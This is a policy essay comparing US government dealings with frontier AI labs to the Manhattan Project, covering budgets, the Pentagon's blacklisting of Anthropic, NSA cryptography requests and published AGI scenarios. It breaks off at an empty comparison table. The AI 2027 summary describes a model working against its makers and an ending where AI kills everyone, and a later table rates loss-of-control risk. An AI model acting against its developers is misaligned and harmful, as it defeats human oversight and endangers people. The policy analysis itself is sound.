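Adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project's $2 billion would be roughly $35 billion now. But the US economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so the project took up a larger share of it than $35 billion would today. Researchers therefore usually compare spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

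At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that the same share in mid-2025 would be about $122 billion a year. Levin and Maas had calculated $80 billion in 2020, when the economy was smaller.

| Spending | Amount | Compared with $122 billion |
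|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, in one year | $122 billion | 100% |
| Federal commitments to Genesis, over an unstated period | $5 billion | 4% |
| Senate's draft limit for Genesis at the Energy Department, fiscal 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's operating costs, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $70 billion a year | 57% |
| AI companies' capital spending worldwide, May 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion a year | About 800% |

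The table's estimate for Genesis is generous, because it assumes that agencies will spend the whole $5 billion as cash in a single year. Even so, the government would have to spend 24 times that to match the Manhattan Project's peak, or about 260 times the Senate's figure.

Private companies together have already passed that level, and one of them is approaching it alone. In May 2026 Epoch AI put capital spending on AI, which covers things like chips and data centres, at close to $1 trillion a year. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November showed quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, more than three times the total that federal agencies had committed to Genesis. Much of this went on serving customers,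 an expense the Manhattan Project did not have.

The same filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than seven times what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, scaled to today's economy, but Anthropic will pay it over many years. If the payments were spread evenly over seven years, for example, this one company would spend $128 billion a year on AI, about the same share of the American economy as the government spent on the bomb in its most expensive year.

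In 2020, when no AI lab had secured multibillion-dollar yearly funding, Levin and Maas expected a Manhattan-scale AGI effort to be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". They defined such an effort as one with at least ten times the resources of existing projects, which now implies a much larger programme than matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would. Ten times Anthropic's current costs would be $700 billion a year, or about 2.3% of GDP. A government that wanted to dwarf the frontier labs as the Army had dwarfed university physics would need a programme almost six times as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project.

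### How much computing a national project could buy

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computing power, and invest a share of GDP similar to that spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They left open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on companies. They assumed ample political support but did not predict that the project would happen.

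Berg and Ho based their main calculation on Apollo spending, which they put at 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year. Levin and Maas give 0.4%. Berg and Ho counted all of NASA's funding, including programmes other than the moon landings.

Their estimate works as follows:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. That is about $195 billion of hardware a year.
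2. Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, performs about 22 billion calculations a second for each dollar of its price. Berg and Ho expected this to improve by 30% a year. Three years of purchases would then provide about 1.7 × 10²² calculations a second.
3. The chips run for 100 days and achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. Using less precise arithmetic doubles their output.
4. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

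OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so this run would be nearly 6,000 times larger. Because the estimate is proportional to the budget, it falls to about 6 × 10²⁸ calculations at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, which was half of Apollo's. That is still almost 3,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and supposed that nearly all of those chips went to one project. That would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It was about 500 times the size of the largest training run up to July 2025 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

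Berg and Ho thought electricity would be less of an obstacle than chips. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They suggested using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first and to requisition power from nearby plants, but the Act no longer allows requisitions.

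A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when a government most wanted the project. A sudden increase in demand could also raise chip prices. And developers normally test new methods at gradually increasing sizes before committing to a huge run, which takes time. Berg and Ho acknowledged all three problems, and the last is probably the hardest to solve by spending more.

Private investment has grown so much since July 2025 that the size of the budget is no longer the unusual part of their scenario. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported spending of nearly $1 trillion a year, about four times the budget assumed in the scenario, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI's covers the whole world. The spending is also divided among many companies, which use their chips for search, advertising and customer requests as well as training. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*,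 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

A national project could therefore add more by combining computers than by buying them. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest American project four or five times as much computing and advance progress in scale by about a year. But Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years, which would leave less for a government to add by pooling. Pooling would also require the companies' consent or powers that the government may not have, whereas Congress could fund a purchasing programme with an ordinary appropriation.

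### Who paid and who kept control

Under the Commission's proposal, the government would have paid AI companies, but in Genesis companies have given the government a good deal of support. Companies and other partners had promised more than $800 million by July 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and $2.5 billion by November. The pledges were mainly for computing, access to models and technical help, with some direct funding. Microsoft offered $40 million in cloud services and credits and $20 million in engineering help, and IBM offered $50 million in access to quantum computers, Huxiu reported. If these figures are list prices, the contributions probably cost the companies less than the totals suggest.

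The companies still own the models they lend. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department began asking researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models under Genesis. This could make the government itself a model developer. But Chinese labs could download such a model too, so building one would be a poor way to acquire a capability that rivals lack.

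Neither Genesis nor the Pentagon committee has given officials authority over the frontier labs, and neither prevents the labs from competing. Secrecy varies with the subject. Some of the challenges the White House added in July concern parts and materials for nuclear weapons, and teams working on those will presumably need security clearances. The Pentagon committee may put some of its findings on AGI in a classified annex.

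## How the government has dealt with AI companies in practice

Between July 2025 and December 2026, the federal government bought AI from frontier labs, blacklisted one of them, discussed owning shares in three, and invited developers to submit models for testing. It also reportedly asked three companies to halt one line of research. It did not take over any of these companies. Officials relied mostly on money, contracts and requests, and made little use of their legal powers to compel production.

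### The Pentagon as a customer

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office said the contracts were meant to speed up the department's "adoption of advanced AI capabilities" (CDAO, 2025). The department may spend up to $200 million on each contract, but it can spend much less.

These contracts are the closest the government has come to the Commission's proposal, because they offer federal money to leading AI companies. But the four ceilings add up to $800 million, less than 1% of the $122 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. $200 million is about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon left the four companies competing with each other, and it wanted to use their technology, not to acquire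 AGI. The contracts were the mildest form of state sponsorship, close to ordinary purchasing.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which meant a supplier could not forbid any use that the law allowed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused two days later.

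Hegseth apparently dropped his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on it. He and Trump used the government's power as a buyer instead. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

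The threat to use the Defense Production Act seems to contradict the risk designation, because the Act is for things the military needs and the designation is for things it should keep out. The government answers that the more the military depends on a product, the more dangerous it is if the supplier's restrictions might stop it working at a critical moment. Anthropic said it kept its restrictions because AI was too unreliable to use safely in autonomous weapons, and because domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

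Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

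| Government action | Effect | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a 2018 law on secure purchasing | Excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld in September |
| Designation under a second law | Gave the Pentagon a separate legal basis for treating Anthropic as a risk | Struck down in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred them from any business with Anthropic | Blocked in August |
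| Trump's order to agencies | Banned Anthropic's technology across the government | Blocked in August |

Together the rulings allow the Pentagon to refuse a company's product and keep it out of work done for the Pentagon, but not to cut the company off from contractors' other business. An aircraft maker, for example, could use Claude to plan airliner deliveries but not to design a fighter for the Air Force. This may still change, since Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court. The majority in Washington rejected the company's claim of retaliation, while Lin accepted it.

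Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the $200 million contract was worth. A company that sells to other companies can lose customers who fear trouble with the Pentagon, even if they can legally buy from it. Anthropic still kept its terms, its models and its owners. The designation was a customer's decision to exclude a supplier. The wider order to contractors, which Lin blocked, was an attempt at state direction because it restricted whom private companies could deal with.

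Groves bargained with Du Pont because he needed it, but Hegseth had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors and could do without Anthropic. A government that depended on a single lab for AGI would have less bargaining power in such a dispute, and might therefore be more tempted to force the lab to comply.

### The 2026 order on frontier AI security

In spring 2026 Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos, a new model, was too powerful for immediate public release. Trump's advisers drafted an order on the security of such models, but on 21 May he refused to sign it because he feared it could help China catch up, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

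The order asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the process. They had to create classified tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and decide what result would make it a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software flaws.

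Trump's executive order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A developer could therefore release a model without showing it to anyone and still comply with the order. Google and Microsoft had promised in May, before Trump signed the order, to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

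Critics disagreed about how much a voluntary system could do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" and called on Congress to act, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the order as "voluntary in form" but pointed to the institutions it created, including tests run by the NSA and a period for review before release. A later president who wanted to make review compulsory would already have the testers and the threshold, but would still need legal authority.

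The lawyers' reading gained some support in December, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but did not name the models or explain what power officials had used. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, or that they raised objections and the company chose to wait.

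If officials forbade releases, the government was directing the labs in a way Trump had publicly disavowed. If the companies chose to wait, the arrangement was formally voluntary, but they may have felt pressured. By June every frontier lab had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused a Pentagon request. A lab that hopes to keep federal customers has a reason to accept the NSA's advice even without a legal duty to.

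The order also shows that the administration's priorities have changed. In *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House describes Trump's orders on the technology as running from "clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026".

### Shares in AI companies

Three days after signing the security order, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On 10 June he said he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public, and added that if they did, "the public will become very rich".

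OpenAI had been promoting a version of the idea for some time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, first raised it with the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund". Under the plan officials were discussing in June, OpenAI would give shares to the government for free, and the government would put them in the fund. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American.

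The government already holds stakes in other companies, and the size of those stakes is a poor guide to how much control it has. It owns roughly a tenth of the chip maker Intel but has no seat on the board, while a single "golden share" in US Steel gives it a veto over some major decisions. Five per cent of OpenAI would carry little influence on its own, but with a similar veto it could let a president block a merger or the sale of a data centre. No published account of OpenAI's offer mentions such a right.

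Anthropic apparently did not take part. A person familiar with the matter said the company was not in talks about shares, although other reports described early discussions between officials and both companies. Trump did not claim any legal power to demand shares, so a deal would require the companies' consent or a new law.

Writers have interpreted OpenAI's offer in opposite ways. Tech Times presented it as a plan the company advanced for its own purposes, since a government that owns part of a company has an interest in its success. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, described it as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. These accounts could both be true, since Altman made his pitch more than a year before Trump's remarks, but the Financial Times reported that the 5% offer was meant to reduce political pressure in Washington. The government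 does not appear to have received any shares by early December 2026. A completed deal would have given it part ownership, which is well short of nationalization.

### The NSA and research on breaking codes

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Someone who could solve them quickly enough could, for example, eavesdrop on a customer logging in to a bank. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer, "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics.

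By then officials had apparently gone further in private. Two people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but he could not tell whether every lab had agreed.

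The companies and the NSA have been less direct. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause or a request for one. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

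The NSA probably made a request. The New York Times, Reuters and Axios all reported one, and none of the companies has publicly denied it. Altman seemed to confirm the general arrangement when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine "who sees what when" in this field. It is less certain how completely the labs complied, because the most detailed account comes from two anonymous people.

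#### From a request to rules

The sources told Reuters that the NSA had also shared proposed rules with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. The companies would also have to limit how ordinary customers could use their models for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the government intended the rules to be binding or which agency would enforce them.

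Clearances are normal for private employees who work on secret government contracts, but the government has rarely required them for theoretical science. The proposal resembles the "restricted data" rules for nuclear research. The statute behind those rules does not cover mathematics, so a lab that refused to follow the NSA's rules might win in court.

The strongest reason for restricting the research is the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. A method for breaking a widely used code is also unusually dangerous to publish, because attackers could use it at once, while banks, hospitals and ministries need years to replace their systems. Even after speeding up a plan that would have taken several years, Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving to post-quantum encryption until the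 first half of 2027.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks restrictions will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. He told Reuters that the government was "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research" and that no one could "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause would have erased about two-thirds of the American lead. Some cryptographers who are not American citizens could also lose access to their own results if the government classified that work.

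Altman's and Soghoian's views are easier to reconcile than they first appear. The government has a good case for controlling who sees a particular method of attack until people have replaced the systems it threatens. It has a much weaker case for stopping the search for other vulnerabilities, because operators need to know what to replace and foreign researchers will keep looking. The US government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

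The companies' own employees did the research on company computers, so "nationalising" overstates what happened. "Informal state direction" better describes a request that three large companies obeyed. This episode came closer to the Manhattan Project in its secrecy than any of the others, but officials wanted the labs to slow down, which was the opposite of the Commission's aim.

Trump has since put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force". VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the agency. VandeHei also considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. That gives intelligence officials a lasting part in decisions about frontier AI, whatever happens to the proposed rules.

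### The argument over nationalization

Sanders wants the public to own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This would give the government far more influence than OpenAI's offer would, since holding half the votes in a company is close to full control. His plan is the closest a prominent politician has come in 2026 to proposing nationalization.

The best argument for public ownership is that taxpayers helped to create AI companies' value and should receive part of it. Supporters point out that today's models draw on decades of publicly funded research, and that the companies benefit from export controls and other public policies. Supporters also argue that owning shares would give the government leverage over how companies use their most powerful systems.

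Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, rejects both conclusions in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns companies outright, from a "soft" form that includes minority stakes and profit-sharing. He opposes both because they are based on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that broad taxes could spread the gains and general regulations could deal with the risks.

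Taxes are a good answer to the claim about fairness, but a tax on profits collects little from a company that is still losing money, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, even while its investors become much richer. Shares would give the public part of that gain, though OpenAI's 5% would come to only $125 a person. They would also expose the public to a fall in value, and Masnick asks in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) who would bear the loss if the AI market dropped. He also asks how the money would reach the public, which Trump has not explained.

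Thierer's main argument is that competition in markets is a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and they would sometimes choose badly. The Manhattan Project supports his argument, since it benefited from the Navy's separate work on a method that the project's own planners had passed over.

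Thierer is right that a single national project and a fund that held 5% of several companies without ever voting its shares both rest on doubts about leaving AI entirely to the market, but his argument is stronger against the national project. That project would end competition between frontier labs, so a mistake by its managers could hold back the whole field. The fund would leave managers at each company free to pursue different ideas.

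A passive fund would still create a conflict of interest. The government writes safety rules for the companies, and as a shareholder it would lose money when a rule reduced their profits. It might also favour the companies it owned over smaller rivals. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the fund independent managers, but a president who wanted to protect the fund's value could still pressure regulators.

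Masnick spends much of his article on hypocrisy. He notes that technology investors who attacked Joe Biden's voluntary agreements with AI companies said little when Trump discussed taking stakes. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether public ownership is a good idea. His questions about who gets the money and who bears the losses are harder for supporters to answer.

Opponents of nationalization could also cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Because Anthropic was a private company, it could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans and sue the government when officials retaliated. The managers of a nationalized lab would have much less room to refuse. Supporters could reply that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon, and that Congress can ban surveillance. That reply is persuasive for weapons, which governments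 have long controlled, but weaker for surveillance of citizens, because it relies on Congress to restrain officials who would already own the tool.

The participants also mean very different things by "nationalization". Masnick applies it to a 5% stake, Soghoian to restrictions on one field of mathematics, and Thierer to almost any shared ownership. Of the proposals they discuss, only Sanders's plan comes near a takeover of the companies, and Congress has not adopted it.

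### Who paid, owned and commanded in these cases

The Pentagon bought services under modest spending caps, while private investors and customers funded the frontier labs. The government appears to own no part of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, although one of the three has offered it shares.

The government's command over AI companies is harder to judge. Officials failed to make Anthropic change its terms, but they apparently persuaded three companies to stop some research and may have held back several models. The known cases could understate the government's influence, because companies that quietly comply may leave no record of it, unlike those whose refusals lead to public disputes.

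Rivals could keep developing frontier models, and no official in these episodes proposed merging the labs. The government's interest in secrecy grew most, from ordinary contract security in 2025 to proposed clearances for privately funded mathematics in 2026. All of this happened under one president, who refused to sign a security order and signed a version of it 12 days later. A few decisions made this way show what officials were willing to try, but they are not a settled policy of state direction.

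## How the official calls compare with scenarios and forecasts

Writers outside government have described a state AGI project in much more detail than any official has. Some predict one, some hope to prevent one, and others are planning for the possibility. They address questions the Commission left open in 2024, such as who would run the project and what would happen to labs outside it.

### What a scenario can show

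A scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of events, in enough detail for readers to check whether each event follows from the one before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a well-known example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They compare the exercise to the US military's simulations of a war over Taiwan. They wrote the story one period at a time, discarded the result and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

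Writing a scenario exposes gaps in an idea. If the president takes over a company in the story, the writer has to find a motive, a legal power and a reason for researchers to keep working afterwards. If the writer can't, the idea has a problem. But a coherent scenario can still be unlikely. If five steps must all happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has only a 33% chance. Extra detail lowers that figure further, even though it often makes the scenario more convincing.

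Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario one of many possible futures and say they are much less certain about what happens after 2026. They still aim for accuracy and give dates, so readers can check the scenario against later events.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He describes this mainly as a forecast, though he also argues that the country will need such a project. One early critic, Kannegieter (2024), thought the essay's assumptions about the arrival of AGI needed more scrutiny, in *AI Timelines and National Security*.

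In his account, private labs' models improve each year until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Then a discovery frightens the government, perhaps that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon or hack a critical system, or that Chinese spies are inside the labs. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress begin to ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, the labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expects the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

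Aschenbrenner's precedent for such a sudden change is the spring of 2020. In late February many officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The comparison makes the speed believable, but Covid was already killing people when Congress acted. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, Congress would have to spend trillions on a danger that most voters had not yet felt.

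He writes that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", although it might. The labs could work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud companies. In a footnote he points out that private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would leave far more in private hands than nuclear weapons production does. The companies might keep their shareholders, but the government would be in charge of a single national project, and no separate American frontier lab would remain.

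He gives several reasons for government control. He thinks superintelligence would be a weapon, and that elected governments, not chief executives, should command weapons. Private companies could not protect model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Competing labs would also find it hard to slow down for safety, for fear of falling behind, whereas a merged project could give up some of its lead to run more tests. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle these decisions competently.

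The argument about theft doesn't require a merger. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard data centres at several competing companies, as they already do for arms manufacturers. The argument about slowing down is a better reason to merge, since it depends on ending competition between the labs. But it works only if the merged project is well ahead of China and the officials who created it to win a race would agree to delay it.

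The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that states could control uranium and plutonium because both are scarce physical materials, but a thief can copy stolen model weights without limit, and training methods spread through published papers. Aschenbrenner also worries about copying, which is one reason he wants military-grade security. He and Dubach disagree about whether any government could keep such secrets for long enough. The Manhattan Project offers little encouragement, since it failed to keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos.

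### The government's part in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a slower process, in which the government gains control through a contract. They invent a leading American company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and a Chinese one called DeepCent.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China centralizes first. Its leaders begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, gradually merging the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent and sending most new chips to one huge site beside a nuclear power station. In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research.

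In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a new model that is almost as good at hacking as the best humans. A White House memo lists options up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry warn the president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

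The government's demands grow through the year. In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreign staff and people sympathetic to AI safety. By August officials are wiretapping employees and have drawn up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from weaker American labs and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The government expands the contract again and joins the company's managers on an "Oversight Committee".

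The story then splits into two endings, and *AI 2027* recommends neither. In one, the committee carries on at almost full speed and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, which a summary of the scenario calls the slowdown, the United States combines its leading AI projects under OpenBrain and brings in outside safety researchers. Humans stay in control, but a small committee of company leaders and officials holds power over the most capable AI.

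Each step in the story is a response to the latest shock, and no official decides to nationalize the industry. The contract provides the legal basis for most of the steps, so OpenBrain has to agree. The company goes along partly because only the executive branch could stop it. This gradual process is more plausible than a sudden seizure, which would face the obstacles Truman met in 1952.

The August plan is harder to believe. The Defense Production Act no longer allows requisitions, so officials would have to use its disputed allocation power to take data centres from one company and give them to another, and the labs that lost them would sue. The story only requires the plan to exist in August, so this legal problem doesn't undermine the events before the two endings. It matters more in the slowdown ending, where the government combines the projects.

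### A project as one choice among several

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. They prefer an international agreement to build the ability to halt frontier AI development, and eventually to halt it. The other two alternatives are for governments to leave companies mostly alone, or to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

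They rate each course on four risks.

| Course | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are two researchers' judgements. They think a national project would make it harder for terrorists to obtain dangerous models, since fewer organizations would have them, but would also alarm rival states and give enormous power to whoever ran it. Their main worry is losing control of a superintelligence, and they think a national project would not reduce that risk, because a government in a hurry would be no better than a company at controlling one.

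Barnett and Scher write that the US government could begin such a project by nationalizing the labs, building its own, partnering with companies or favouring one developer over the rest. They also list seven ways the project could fail. For example, China could overtake it, or the AI could be too weak to overcome nuclear deterrence, which would leave the United States without the military dominance it wanted. They think the government will probably try something like this, but consider it too dangerous.

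Barnett and Scher do see one possible advantage. If one project did all American frontier development, alarmed officials would have fewer developers to stop. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about slowing down, but Barnett and Scher have less faith that leaders would use the opportunity.

In a contingency plan dated September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would make a government AGI project safer if one began. She takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. Under her plan, Congress would create a board of technical experts that could block the training of a new model, and both junior staff and senior leaders could call an emergency pause. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that began in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and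 a half hours to less than one.

Her plan addresses safety, which the Commission's proposal did not mention. She also wants project leaders to keep the option of abandoning rapid development if they find they can't do it safely, which conflicts with the Commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing". The head of a programme with that purpose would have trouble presenting a halt to Congress as a success.

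### Did the writers and officials influence each other?

Both groups used an existing comparison to the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas had described a Manhattan-scale AGI effort in 2020, and in July 2020 a user of the forecasting site Metaculus asked *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024. The Washington Post reported on the draft order for military "Manhattan Projects" in July 2024, and the Commission made its recommendation that November. The other three works followed between April and September 2025, and Trump signed the Genesis order in November 2025.

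The clearest evidence of influence runs from the Commission to later writers. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the 2024 recommendation as a sign that the government may seek more control over AI. Barnett and Scher cite both the Commission and Aschenbrenner when they describe a national project as a prominently discussed path. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews to study how to secure such a project, also cites the Commission's call. The official proposal made it easier to argue that the subject deserved serious work, though none of these writers needed the Commission to give them the idea.

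Influence in the other direction is plausible but harder to establish. Aschenbrenner wanted it. Fortune (2025) compares his essay to the "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch in which the diplomat George Kennan warned American leaders of the Soviet threat. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before the essay brought it into the mainstream. Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka publicly recommended the essay in September 2024, so it had reached people close to the next president before the Commission reported.

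The two proposals give mixed evidence on whether the Commission borrowed from Aschenbrenner's essay. He suggested defence contracts with labs and cloud providers, and five months later the Commission asked for contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Both expected competition with China to drive the work. But the Commission could have reached these ideas on its own, since anyone familiar with the Pentagon would think of contracts and it exists to study competition with China. It also left out his most distinctive ideas, including the merger, the secure site and the chain of command. If its members did borrow from the essay, they took the title and the funding but dropped most of his reasons for state control.

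*AI 2027* came too late to affect the 2024 recommendation. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, but the Genesis order, issued six months later, has little in common with the scenario. Trump did not use the order to single out one lab for support or to ask for control over any.

This uncertainty affects how much credit Aschenbrenner deserves for the match between his forecast and the official language. If officials spoke of a Manhattan Project because his essay had popularized the phrase, the match is weak evidence that he foresaw how governments would behave. It would be stronger evidence if they were acting on the same fears he described.

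### The scenarios and the record to December 2026

The table compares the two most detailed predictions with what the government had done by early December 2026.

| | Aschenbrenner's Project | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
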